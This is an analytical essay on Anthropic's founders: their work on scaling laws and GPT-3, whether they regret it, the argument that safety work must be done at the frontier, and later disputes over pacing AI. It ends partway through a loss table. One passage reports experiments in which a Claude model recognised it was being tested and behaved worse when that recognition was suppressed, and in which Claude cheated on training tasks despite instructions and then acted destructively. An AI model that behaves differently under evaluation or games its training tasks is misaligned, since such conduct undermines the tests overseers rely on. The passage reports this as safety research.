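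Daniela bore less responsibility than her brother because she co-wrote neither paper. When she mentioned GPT-3 in 2022, she sounded as if she were listing achievements. She told Roose that the group had left OpenAI with "this vision" of training large models with safety at the forefront. Her worries in 2022 were about the lack of regulation and how quietly people were coming to depend on AI systems.

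The closest thing to discomfort is a wish that AI were moving more slowly. Patel asked Amodei whether a shortage of training data might hold progress back. Amodei guessed that it wouldn't, and added, "Maybe it would be better if it was, but it won't be." In its essay, Anthropic similarly wrote that it might prefer the transition to advanced AI to take centuries rather than years or decades. Neither remark addresses who had made AI move so fast. Amodei did name ChatGPT as the starting gun for the Chinese companies then trying to catch up, but OpenAI had released it long after he left.

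The essay is the most revealing of these documents because it recounts how future members of Anthropic's founding team made the idea of scaling precise in 2019 and then, "justified in part by these results", led the effort to train GPT-3. It calls GPT-3 arguably the first modern large language model. A footnote adds that the team also wanted to move towards AI systems that could read and write, so that researchers could more easily experiment with ones able to "engage with human values". Amodei had described the same purpose to Hao in 2019. Anthropic presents the episode as evidence that its founders understood early how fast AI would progress. Later in the essay, Anthropic explains that it avoids publishing capabilities research, but it never connects this policy to its founders' work on scaling and GPT-3.

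### Where the impression of remorse came from

Many people nevertheless remember early Anthropic as full of remorse, probably because of Roose's article more than anything else. Roose wrote that dread was "a dominant theme" of his visit. One employee told him he had trouble falling asleep because of his worries about AI, and another put the chance of a rogue AI destroying humanity within a decade at 20%. Some compared themselves to Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that built the atomic bomb and is now the standard example of a scientist troubled by his own creation. The article came out ten days before the film *Oppenheimer* opened.

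Roose's article describes fear of the future. Most of the company's 160 employees had not worked on GPT-3, and those who compared themselves to Oppenheimer were thinking about the moral choices in front of them. Amodei worried about the product he was about to launch, asking "is the model going to do something terrible that we didn't pick up on?" Roose also writes that the co-founders had noticed at OpenAI how easily models became smarter as they grew, and feared that ever larger ones would soon reach a dangerous tipping point. According to the article, they first considered studying other companies' models but then decided that they needed to build powerful ones themselves, which suggests that they were not recoiling from their own discovery.

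The founders had also left OpenAI, held back a chatbot and stopped publishing part of their research, and Amodei rarely appeared in public. These facts could suggest regret over GPT-3, but other explanations fit them at least as well. Amodei told Patel that he was proud of his low profile, and that he kept it because wanting a crowd's approval can destroy a person's ability to think independently. He did not give atonement, or even a wish to avoid hype, as a reason.

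### Admission or prudence

One can still argue that the restraint was a tacit admission. Anthropic's rules would have discouraged both the size of GPT-3 and the publication of so much practical detail in 2020. The company's stated reason for its publication policy, that it does not want to advance the rate of progress, is general, and nothing in it suggests that the concern began in 2021. The founders also adopted these strict rules shortly after doing the opposite, and people who do that have often learned something from the experience.

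The wording fits prudence better than regret. Amodei and Anthropic were describing what the company should do from then on, and they presented the rules as a way of balancing risks, without mentioning a mistake. Also, few organisations were seriously trying to build giant language models in 2019, but by 2022 there was something much more like a race, so the same behaviour could have had different effects.

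The best evidence that Amodei's caution was not a tacit admission of regret is that it predates GPT-3. He was keeping his memo from most people by 2018, and according to Hao he wanted to withhold GPT-3 before anyone had built it. Regret over the model could have made him more cautious, but nothing he said between 2021 and 2023 suggests that it did.

His long record of caution makes the publications of 2020 harder to excuse, though. If he already thought in 2017 that spreading the idea of scaling might be dangerous, he can't say that the danger became visible only after GPT-3. He could more plausibly say that he misjudged how far the method would go. He told Patel that when he first looked at GPT-3, it seemed to have captured "the essence of language", and he wondered how much more scaling it needed. He thought adding reinforcement learning might be more efficient than making the models bigger,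 and said of this, "I was not prescient." He still expected scaling to keep working, but he misjudged how much other laboratories could gain from scaling their own models. That might make publication look less reckless, but he has not used it as a defence.

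## The argument that safety work must be done at the frontier

Anthropic held Claude back from release in 2022 and did not publish most of its capabilities research, but it kept training models close to the best in the world. Its founders present this as part of the plan, arguing that a company concerned with safety has to work at the frontier, with the most capable models of the day. This has become their usual answer to people who say Anthropic is taking part in a race it warns about.

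The argument combines three claims. The first is that people can properly test safety methods only on very capable models. The second is that a leading company can get its rivals to behave better, a hope Dario Amodei calls the "race to the top". The third is that if powerful AI is coming whatever anyone does, careful developers should be among those who build it.

Any of these claims could be true while the others were false, and each depends on a different condition. Safety research requires access to a strong model. Anthropic can influence other companies only if it succeeds, because few companies copy one that is losing. The claim about careful builders depends on the technology coming anyway, which is the hardest part to establish.

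### The case for being there

Amodei made the research case most fully in August 2023, when Patel asked him how Anthropic could afford to keep up. His example was debate between two models with a person as judge, a method he said he and his OpenAI colleagues had written about in 2018. Training rewards the winning arguments, in the hope that people can judge arguments about questions they could not have answered alone. When researchers tried it, the models argued too badly for the method to work. If neither side makes sense, the verdict is a poor guide to which side is right, and training on it teaches the models little. Amodei said that a debate worth judging needs models "at or maybe even beyond on some topics the current frontier".

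He said anyone can invent a method without such models, but he thought that was a very small part of the work. In his view, most of the learning comes from trying a method on a real system and seeing how it breaks. He described scaling and safety as "two snakes that are coiled with each other". He conceded that interpretability had made a lot of progress without frontier models. But OpenAI had recently used a powerful model to help explain the inner parts of a weaker one, and Anthropic had found this useful too, which he had not expected three years earlier.

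Amodei explained the race to the top on the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2024, again using interpretability as his example. One of Anthropic's early teams, led by Chris Olah, worked on it and published the results, though the work had no commercial use for three or four years. Other companies then took it up, some because it inspired them and some because they didn't want to look less responsible. To encourage this, Amodei told researchers who joined Anthropic for its interpretability work to let the companies they had turned down know why. Once rivals have copied a practice, Anthropic loses its advantage and has to come up with a new one, which raises the standard again. He said the aim is "setting things up so that all of us can be the good guy".

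Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes Anthropic's standard wording of the claim about careful builders. Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company thinks it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to cede that ground".

Amodei (2026) gave the reasoning behind this in November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the odds of disaster from AI aren't fixed like those of a throw of dice. Whether a model can help somebody build a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and tests, and whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back. On this view, a careful developer can lower the danger without changing when AI arrives.

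Together, the claims make a serious case that a researcher who stays away from the frontier gives up the best experiments and most of the influence while delaying AI only slightly, or not at all.

### From close behind to out in front

In 2022 Amodei wanted models "reasonably close to state of the art", and in its March 2023 essay Anthropic worried about falling far behind. Both statements implied that Anthropic only needed to be near the frontier. By August 2023 the problem was the cost of staying there. Amodei agreed that the best models then cost around $100 million to train, and Patel asked what Anthropic would do when its rivals were spending $10 billion.

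Amodei saw three possibilities. Anthropic could give up working at the frontier and study weaker models, though he doubted that it would learn enough, or fast enough, to make this worthwhile. It could find the money and accept the trade-offs, which he thought were positive on balance because of the race to the top. The third possibility was that the danger might by then have grown enough for companies or governments to slow scaling. He said Anthropic supported that and added, "I hope things go in that direction".

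In *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?*, an April 2024 episode of The Ezra Klein Show, Amodei put the cost of models then in training at close to $1 billion and expected it to reach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Klein said that soon only the biggest players could afford this. Amodei largely agreed, saying a developer would have to be a giant company, work with one, or get the money from a government. Anthropic was already getting billions from Amazon, and it had just released Claude 3, which Klein said many people considered the strongest model available.

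In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei applied the claim about careful builders to countries as well as companies. If every company in the democracies stopped developing AI, he wrote, authoritarian countries would continue. He called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He thought that at most a "slight moderation" was possible, in which democracies would deny autocracies advanced chips for a few years and use the lead to build more carefully.

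By June 2026, Dario Amodei was describing leadership as useful in itself. When Emily Chang asked him in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* whether it felt good to overtake OpenAI, he said the value of being the preeminent company lay in "having the ability to pull the ecosystem along with us". He also said that Anthropic was very far ahead in model quality.

This is a change from the claim that safety research must be done at the frontier, which justifies only keeping up with the leaders, even in second place. Influence, as Amodei described it to Chang, grows with the size of the lead, so it can justify going as fast as possible. In 2022 he had said that Anthropic shouldn't build models way bigger than other people's, but such a limit is inconsistent with wanting to be preeminent.

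The argument is much older. In the 2022 interview, Amodei already said he wanted large models for safety research and hoped to set an example. According to Karen Hao's reporting, he held part of this view in 2019, when he wanted OpenAI to get ahead of its rivals so that careful people would have time to make the technology safe. The founders therefore had most of the frontier argument before they started Anthropic, rather than coming to it after a period of remorse.

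Amodei hoped for a slowdown in AI development in 2023 but thought it mostly impossible in January 2026. Eight months later, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about that summer. He still described Anthropic's course as a middle way between not building AI and building it recklessly, but he no longer thought that investing in safety alone was enough.

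### Does safety research need the best models?

Some problems that worry researchers today could hardly have shown up in weak models. Amodei reports that in tests before its release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise that it was being tested. When Anthropic's interpretability researchers altered the inner workings of a test model so that it no longer treated the situation as an evaluation, its behaviour got worse. A developer who doesn't know about this problem will trust test results too much, and can't discover it by studying a model that can't tell a test from ordinary use.

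In another experiment, which used Anthropic's real training environments, researchers told Claude not to cheat on tasks where cheating was possible. It cheated anyway, and afterwards behaved destructively in other ways too, as if it had decided that it was a bad person. The researchers fixed this by telling Claude that cheating was welcome, because it would help them understand the environments. It is hard to imagine anyone predicting the problem or the fix from theory, which was Amodei's point to Patel about learning by experiment.

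But safety research can need a capable model without needing one of the most capable. Debate requires models that can argue coherently, and that requirement doesn't rise when a rival releases a better model. Similarly, the experiments with human feedback gave useful results on models a small fraction of GPT-3's size.

Studying problems that only the newest models have does require those models. But then developers are creating the problems they need to study. Amodei would answer that somebody will build such models anyway, so the research claim depends on the claim that the technology is coming regardless.

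Researchers can also study the best models without building them. Anthropic's founders at first considered working on other companies' models, but in 2021 they had little reason to expect a rival to give them much access. One of Amodei's November proposals for legislation, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), is for evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same kind of access as employees. These outsiders could do a good deal of frontier safety research without owning a frontier company, though they would still depend on their hosts and couldn't decide how a model is trained. This middle course was not among the three options of 2023, but Amodei now recommends it.

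### Have rivals followed?

The best evidence for a race to the top is probably the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic published in September 2023. The policy sorts models into levels by how dangerous their abilities could be and sets safeguards for each. A company that follows it should not train or release a more dangerous model until the matching safeguards are ready. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies. The order of events fits Amodei's account, but governments were also pressing companies for commitments at the time, so Anthropic's example was not the only influence.

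Interpretability is a weaker example than Amodei suggests. Olah was already leading interpretability research at OpenAI before he helped found Anthropic, so at least one rival had such a team first. Anthropic may well have made the field bigger and more fashionable, but the main evidence for this is Amodei's own account. He told Chang that DeepMind took up interpretability after Anthropic did, and that Anthropic wanted to do something in biology because of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. That sounds like the ordinary way good laboratories copy each other. He also says that other companies have adopted parts of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written set of principles.

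Laws can constrain companies that don't care about looking responsible. Amodei writes that Anthropic supported SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York, which require large developers to disclose much of what Anthropic was already disclosing. The race to the top may be most effective when a voluntary practice becomes a legal duty, as it did here.

Mikhail Samin, who wrote a long critique of Anthropic in late 2025, sees the company's lobbying very differently. He says it tried to weaken SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill, by removing the state's power to act before harm had occurred. Anthropic's stated reason was that AI safety was too young a field for the state to prescribe methods. Samin accepts that other AI companies behaved worse.

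Amodei admits that leading by example has limits. In the January essay he accuses some AI companies of "disturbing negligence" over the sexualization of children in their models, and doubts that such companies would deal with larger dangers. He expects the commercial race to intensify and make it harder for anyone to focus on the risk of losing control of AI. "I believe the only solution is legislation," he writes. If he is right, the race to the top works least well on the companies that most need to improve, and he says the worst companies can endanger everyone even if the best have excellent practices.

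Safety standards can also weaken over time. According to Samin, the first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy committed Anthropic to manage its plans and finances so that it could pause training, and later versions dropped this without announcing it. In October 2024 the company removed a promise to define each new danger level before training models at the level below, and it acknowledged the change only in a later version. In May 2025, a week before releasing the first model to need stricter security, it relaxed the requirement to protect that model from theft by some of its own employees. Anthropic may have had good reasons for each change, since it was writing rules for a situation nobody had faced. But if it hopes other companies will copy its rules, it has to expect them to copy the loosening too.

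Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that within two days of Amodei's September 2026 essay, the heads of some of the world's largest AI companies had joined calls for a slowdown. This is limited evidence that his appeal succeeded, because agreeing in public is easy. Gibson also describes a call that was already gaining support, so Amodei may have joined a movement as much as led one.

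### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind?

Samin's most serious charge is that Anthropic let people believe it would not push the frontier, and then pushed it. He names two early investors, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Nishad Singh, a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who both had the impression that Anthropic had committed not to do so. The writer Gwern Branwen, who talked to Amodei in October 2022, remembered the plan as building models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but releasing only the second-best ones and waiting for somebody else to go first.

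For a while the company behaved that way. It held back the first Claude, and Claude 2 was weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. Then in March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it said beat its peers on most common tests. Samin complains that Anthropic never told people its policy had changed.

Several Anthropic employees have told another critic that the company never made an explicit commitment, and that this was only something it was generally trying to do at the time. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, offered a better defence in March 2024. He said the Responsible Scaling Policy had replaced careful timing of releases as the company's strategy, and that Anthropic would now scale and release models only within the policy's limits.

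This makes some sense, because a rule about staying in second place doesn't measure danger. The second-best model might be very dangerous and the best one harmless. But holding back the best model limits how much a company excites investors and rivals. The Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't address that, so a company could follow it perfectly and still set off a rush.

The evidence for a promise consists of people's memories of private conversations. Three people independently remember much the same thing, so it's unlikely that they all misheard, though Samin himself isn't sure that Branwen took it as a commitment. In public remarks in 2022, Amodei also talked about not racing ahead, but he didn't promise it. Samin has good grounds for saying that Anthropic let people believe it would hold back. He has not shown that Amodei meant to deceive them. The record would look much the same if Anthropic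 had changed its mind as the competition grew, though it should still have told its investors.

### Mythos and the price of restraint

In June 2026 Amodei told Chang that withholding the model Mythos from public release had hurt Anthropic commercially. Anthropic had withheld it because of what it could do in cyberattacks. Mythos had found 271 new vulnerabilities in Firefox and thousands more inside private companies.

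Of everything the company has done, this best supports the case for having careful developers at the frontier. A less careful developer that got there first might have sold the model to anyone who would pay. What Anthropic did also resembles the plan that Hao attributes to Amodei for GPT-3, which was to build it early and hold it back. Amodei was able to keep to such a plan at Anthropic after failing to make OpenAI do so in 2020, which is a strong argument that the founders were right to leave.

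Anthropic's decision to withhold the model is weaker evidence that anyone should have advanced the frontier at all. The company had a dangerous model to withhold only because it had built one. When it announces that a model can find thousands of security holes, its rivals also learn that such a model is possible, much as they learned from GPT-3 about large language models, and Anthropic's lead is useful only until they catch up.

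The phrase "cede that ground" suggests a fixed number of places at the frontier, so that a careful company keeps out a careless one. But when the founders left OpenAI, OpenAI carried on, and the world had one more company building large models. A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose four companies each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is

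1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%

Adding a fifth, much more careful company with a 1% chance raises the total to 19.4%, so the newcomer makes things slightly worse unless it makes the others safer. It breaks even if its example lowers each rival's risk from 5% to about 4.76%, a cut of about a twentieth. These figures are invented, but they show how much the claim about careful builders depends on the race to the top. In this example, Anthropic needs little influence for its presence to be worthwhile, but a little extra competitive pressure that raised its rivals' risk by the same amount would cancel the benefit.

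Amodei told Chang that he put the chance of civilisational collapse at 10% to 25%, and that he believed Anthropic's actions lower it more than they raise it. Samin quotes other critics who object that the company has never published an estimate of the risk it adds to compare with the risk it removes. Such an estimate would be mostly guesswork, but without one, Amodei's confidence is mostly guesswork too.

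### What Anthropic told investors

In its prospectus, filed in October 2026, Anthropic gave its public purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". The company thus presented developing AI as part of its purpose, not merely as a means of doing safety research. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Very few companies have to list such a risk, although companies list dangers broadly in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

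In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. It will take in outside evaluators, but the rest of what Amodei calls pacing has to apply to the whole industry. The business plan centres on "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety, so as to look like a normal company. Anthropic had recently made a real sacrifice for safety with Mythos, which suggests that he is right about the second point.

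By his count, Anthropic has committed itself to roughly $800 billion of computing. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so at that rate the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue. Revenue had grown 45% in three months, and the company presumably expects it to keep growing. In 2023 Amodei could still talk about dropping back from the frontier if staying there cost too much. That would be very hard now, because a company with obligations on this scale has to keep selling models that customers prefer to the alternatives.

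The blogger Philipp Dubach argues in *Two Anthropics* that the claim about needing to be at the frontier has held up well, but that the race to the top is coming into conflict with what the company has become. By February 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. Money on that scale gives it more influence over rivals and gives them more reason to hurry. Amodei would say that commercial success lets the company act on its values. He could point to Mythos, and to the company's decision to cut off access to its models in China, which he says cost several hundred million dollars when that was a significant share of revenue.

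### Why the argument doesn't reach back to GPT-3

The premise of the frontier argument is that the frontier already exists and is advancing, and its conclusion is that safety work should be done there. The argument could be sound in 2026 and still leave open whether the founders were right to advance the frontier by building GPT-3.

The argument holds up rather badly when applied to 2020. A team that wanted to stay close to the state of the art could have trained a model about the size of Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which was a tenth the size of GPT-3. OpenAI did influence its rivals, but what they copied was GPT-3's size. The argument also depends on careful people controlling the technology, and Amodei now says that he couldn't trust the people who ran OpenAI. By his own account, then, the most capable language model in the world ended up with the wrong people. He may not have known that in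 2019, but he can't easily use this part of the argument to defend his work there.

He has twice come close to applying the argument to the past. In 2025 he told Alex Kantrowitz that he and his colleagues had built GPT-2 and GPT-3 to study human feedback, which applies the research claim directly to those models. That defence justifies building a model larger than GPT-1 much better than it justifies building one with 175 billion parameters.

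The other occasion is the November 2026 essay, where Amodei recalls the "haunting question" he faced around 2016 of whether to work on AI at all. One of his conclusions was that AI's dangers depend on the choices of the people who build it. That is a reason for a careful person to join the field, but not a reason to build the largest language model in the world or to publish how to do it. He adds that the way people build AI matters enormously "in a world with a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". There were very few such actors when he was planning GPT-3, and its success is one of the reasons there are so many in 2026.

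## What Kaplan, Brown, Mann, McCandlish and Clark have said

Dario Amodei made nearly all the arguments described so far. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown, Ben Mann and Jack Clark, who worked with him on the scaling laws, GPT-3 or both, have said much less about that work. They sometimes support his account, but sometimes give rather different reasons for building GPT-3.

### The founders among themselves

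The closest thing to a joint account is *Building Anthropic*, a video conversation that Anthropic released around the end of 2024. CEOInterviews.AI's profile *Tom Brown* lists the seven participants as the two Amodeis, Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown, Clark and Chris Olah. The published transcripts don't reliably identify the speakers, so it is often unclear which founder made a remark.

They remember the work of 2019 and 2020 fondly. One says that making models bigger "kept on eerily working", first with GPT-2 and then with the scaling laws and GPT-3, and that this is how they all came to work closely together.

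They also say they did it for safety, but they explain this in different ways. One founder recalls a common fear that AI would become powerful without understanding human values, or even being able to communicate with people. Language models appealed to the group because a system trained on language would have to learn things people know but don't say. Another founder says human feedback was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", since smaller models weren't smart enough for it. A third says "the scaling work was done as part of the safety team", because good forecasts of AI's progress would help people take safety seriously. Wojciech Zaremba, who wasn't at Anthropic, gave much the same explanation. These reasons are compatible, but human feedback can't have been the whole reason if forecasting was also one.

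Daniela Amodei says that at OpenAI she ran some of the technical teams, including "the scaling org", which makes it more likely that she worked on GPT-3 as a manager. A colleague remembers that after the group finished GPT-3, she asked whether they had heard of trust and safety, the everyday work of stopping customers from abusing a product. She had run such teams at Stripe. The group had thought about misuse since GPT-2, but apparently much less about this routine work.

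Explaining the decision to leave OpenAI, one founder says that with GPT-3 and the scaling laws "we could see it in front of us in 2020", and that unless they acted together soon they would reach "the point of no return". The founder presents GPT-3 as how they learned that powerful AI was coming, but doesn't consider whether building it also brought the point of no return closer.

Another founder says he was reluctant to leave OpenAI, partly because he wasn't sure the world would benefit from another AI lab. He argued for a long time that the new organisation should be a nonprofit devoted to safety research, and gave way only when he accepted the practical constraints. He trusted Dario and Daniela Amodei's judgement on the move, so he was neither of them. He doesn't extend his doubts about founding Anthropic to GPT-3.

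Two of the founders also bring up the physicists of 1939 when discussing whether to believe in a far-fetched technology. One founder contrasts Enrico Fermi, who resisted the idea of an atomic bomb because it seemed crazy, with Leo Szilard and Edward Teller, who took it seriously because they feared it. Brown is more sympathetic to Fermi, whom he describes as a good scientist facing mixed evidence. Neither mentions Szilard's attempt to stop other physicists from publishing, which Amodei admired and which is the part of the story most relevant to people who published the scaling laws.

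Nobody in the video asks whether GPT-3 made powerful AI arrive sooner, or whether the founders should have kept the method secret. That is poor evidence that they have never thought about these questions, because Anthropic made the video about itself and the founders were interviewing one another.

One founder's remark is in tension with the claim that others would have scaled up anyway. He says that when you bet against a consensus, being right even half the time means "you're adding so much that is not being added by anyone else". He is talking about bets in general, but scaling was the group's most successful bet. If it added something that nobody else was adding, the founders probably had a large effect on the pace of AI.

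Mann was not in the video. He co-wrote the 2022 paper by Ganguli and colleagues, which linked the scaling laws to the spread of large models. The paper partly acknowledges that the work sped up AI, but it shows very little about how Mann regards his own part.

### Brown's explanation in August 2020

In *First Public Talk on GPT-3 by Tom Brown*, Brown (2020) told fellow researchers what had led to the model. He spoke a few months after the paper came out, before Anthropic existed and before anyone had much reason to defend the project.

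Brown says GPT-2 was terrible at most of the tasks its makers tried without giving it examples. For summarizing, one of the methods they compared it with picked three random sentences from the article. But larger versions did better, which suggested that still larger ones would be useful. Brown said GPT-2 was "waggling its eyebrows suggestively". The scaling-laws team then replaced the hint with detailed predictions. Brown says he was only tangentially involved in the scaling-laws paper, which credits him with work on its code, but he used its plots to plan GPT-3.

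He says GPT-3 was meant to test three predictions: that the loss would keep falling as the model grew, that a larger model would learn more from examples in its prompt, and that a lower loss would usually mean better results on real tasks. The evidence for these was "enough for OpenAI to be willing to invest" in a hundredfold increase in computing power. He helped build GPT-3, so this is a first-hand account of at least one company spending far more on a model because of the scaling laws.

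Brown put the chance that the curve would hold at about 60%, while the physicists were more confident. Amodei later recalled that when he first saw the scaling in 2019, he thought the odds were about even. Neither man was certain that GPT-3 would work, which is a reason not to judge them as if they had known what would follow. Their uncertainty is a weaker excuse for not planning for success, since both thought success at least as likely as failure.

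Brown never mentions human feedback in the talk as a reason for building GPT-3, though he knew the subject well, having co-written the 2017 and 2019 papers on it. He was explaining a technical paper to technical people. He also said that one of the model's limitations is that it only predicts the next token and won't readily do anything else, which is roughly the problem human feedback is meant to solve. So his talk doesn't refute Amodei's account. But it is hard to believe that feedback was the whole reason for the scaling when the paper's first author could explain the project at length without mentioning it as a reason.

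In 2020 Brown said "the stakes are becoming high", because people were putting far more resources into AI, and he expected AI to reach every part of life within five to ten years. He asked researchers to write down their predictions and what would change their minds. He also wanted more of them to work on making models understandable and reliable, problems he didn't expect GPT-4 to solve. He thought openness was part of acting responsibly, and he urged research groups to keep talking, partly to warn each other of dangers and partly to spread good ideas faster. Less than three years later, Anthropic was withholding most of its capabilities research to avoid speeding up progress.

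By the time of the founders' video, Brown was in charge of Anthropic's computing, and he said he had started out "not thinking stuff would be that fast". He offered this as a reason for sympathy with people who expect slow progress, though it could also support a defence that he hadn't foreseen the consequences. In 2025 he gave an interview to the start-up funder Y Combinator. A machine-written summary of it by Summify lists the scaling laws as a pivotal realisation that drove a great deal of research and development. If the summary is accurate, Brown thinks the scaling laws work sped up AI.

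According to the profile *Tom Brown*, Brown urged countries at a G20 meeting in 2026 to build more data centres. Nothing in his talk or in these later remarks suggests that he regrets GPT-3, though someone could regret it and still want democracies to have data centres now that an AI race is under way.

### Clark's reckoning with GPT-2

In the video, a founder, evidently Clark, remembers sitting in an English airport, using GPT-2 to write fake news articles, and messaging Dario Amodei that the model might have huge implications for policy. He then helped with GPT-2's unusual release. In June 2024, when he was running policy at Anthropic, he looked back on that release. Of all the founders' statements, this one comes closest to public self-examination.

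Clark (2024) writes in *GPT2, Five Years On* that OpenAI's staff looked at GPT-2 and could imagine the larger models to come, because they were already working on the scaling laws. They feared that people would use such systems to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords or money). So OpenAI published a blog post about the dangers and at first released only part of the technology.

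Many people disliked this. Some thought it was strange marketing for a trinket, others thought it betrayed academic norms and the "open" in OpenAI's name, and others thought a group of clueless young people was making claims about a world they didn't understand.

Clark writes that everything on OpenAI's list happened, including good uses such as writing assistants and better dialogue systems. But it mostly happened years later, with much stronger models, and so far the harm has been smaller than he expected. The most disruptive use was probably filling the internet with low-grade text to make money, which OpenAI hadn't listed. He thinks the staff went wrong by imagining what an evil OpenAI would do with the model, when few organisations had OpenAI's skills. Abuse became common only when simple interfaces let anyone use such systems.

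He also criticises OpenAI for warning about impersonation without running an experiment, though he thinks its test of whether people could tell synthetic news from real news was useful.

Clark admits that holding GPT-2 back may have made models like it spread faster. Other groups released models of similar quality, namely Salesforce's CTRL, OpenGPT-2 and GROVER. He suspects there would have been fewer of these if OpenAI had published its model, because fewer people would have wanted "to prove us wrong". Some of those groups would surely have built such models anyway, if only to learn how.

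Clark argues that even a successful restriction would not have lasted. He estimates that training GPT-2 cost at most $100,000 in 2019 and at most $500 in 2024, a 200-fold fall, or nearly threefold a year. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the cost of a model of that class as low as $20. Clark writes that you "cannot control a technology" that gets cheaper so quickly. This is a strong argument against trying to restrict a particular model permanently. It is a much weaker argument against delay, since five years is a long time in AI and some of the fall in cost came from research that the success of these models encouraged.

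When Clark writes that he is "reckoning with my own role in all of this", he mainly means his forecasts and the policies he based on them, though the phrase could easily be quoted as remorse for speeding AI up. He now thinks it better to promote a few ideas that would be good in any future than to design policy for one frightening future. He has become more doubtful about licences for AI developers, restrictions on openly released models and a worldwide halt, because governments rarely give back powers. He still supports one proposal from the 2019 post, that governments should measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

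In the essay, however, Clark is clear that the work sped AI up. He writes that work like GPT-2 brought about the "large-scale industrialization" of AI that was under way in 2024. He also compares GPT-2 to time travel, since OpenAI spent what was then an irrational amount to do something that would soon be cheap and easy. He leaves open whether speeding AI up was bad, and he thinks the group "discovered something important". He would change the release, the evidence and the confidence of the warnings, but he doesn't express regret for having built GPT-2.

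Clark's lesson about forecasting can also make people less cautious, because they might conclude that if OpenAI's warnings in 2019 were premature, today's are too. He sees this difficulty, and writes that strong regulation may become necessary if scaling continues as he expects. He returned to the subject in *Import AI 410*, with an essay on how hard it is to make policy when many of the people involved believe AI could end the world.

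Two issues after the GPT-2 essay, Clark wrote in his newsletter about a Microsoft system that could convincingly imitate a voice from three seconds of speech. Microsoft had described the system but had no plans to release it. Clark expected others to build one anyway, because a technology sometimes spreads less through the original research than through "just showing that something can be done". If he is right, keeping GPT-3's method secret would have only partly helped prevent others from building similar models, as long as OpenAI still announced what GPT-3 could do.

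### Kaplan on the scaling laws

Kaplan (2025) presents the scaling laws as a product of curiosity. In *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, a June 2025 talk to people starting companies, he said he had been a theoretical physicist for most of his career and had doubted his friends when they told him AI was becoming important. When he took up AI, everyone said that big data mattered and that bigger models did better, so he asked how big and how much better, which he called "the dumbest possible question". When researchers told him that learning converged exponentially, he would ask whether they were sure it wasn't a power law.

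He said the precision of the answer "really blew us away" and gave the group great confidence that AI would keep improving. He thinks progress comes from a simple method researchers found that reliably improves AI, not from researchers suddenly having become clever. He said that now "we're turning that crank".

This comes close to saying outright that the scaling laws drove progress. If Kaplan is right that the method matters more than the cleverness of the people using it, then finding and publishing it did a lot to speed everyone up. He describes a similar result for reinforcement learning, which Andy Jones found about four years earlier while working alone on the board game Hex, with perhaps a single graphics chip. Kaplan thought that people had not paid attention to it "soon enough". A scientist can say that about any neglected result, but it would be an odd thing to say for someone who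 wished that AI had advanced more slowly.

His audience wanted to build products, and he encouraged them to build ones that didn't quite work yet, since a better model would soon come along. His tone that day may therefore have reflected the occasion more than his general views.

### Whether loss should limit AI

By late 2026 Kaplan was publicly discussing how to slow AI down, and the proposal under discussion used loss, which his 2020 paper had measured. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He suggested that laboratories agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. He expressed loss as perplexity, another form of the same measure.

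Pachocki had a reason for urgency, because OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years, as Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated from his data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. He also accepted a drawback to sharing the figures, which he said give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

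Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing the losses of Anthropic's own models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote, "We must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight," meaning AI that builds its own successors with nobody in control. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training, but he thought it a poor basis for a limit.

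His first objection is that loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. The table gives figures from his post, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability. The two companies measure loss on different text, so their losses can't be compared.

| Model | Developer | Loss | Capability score |
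|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
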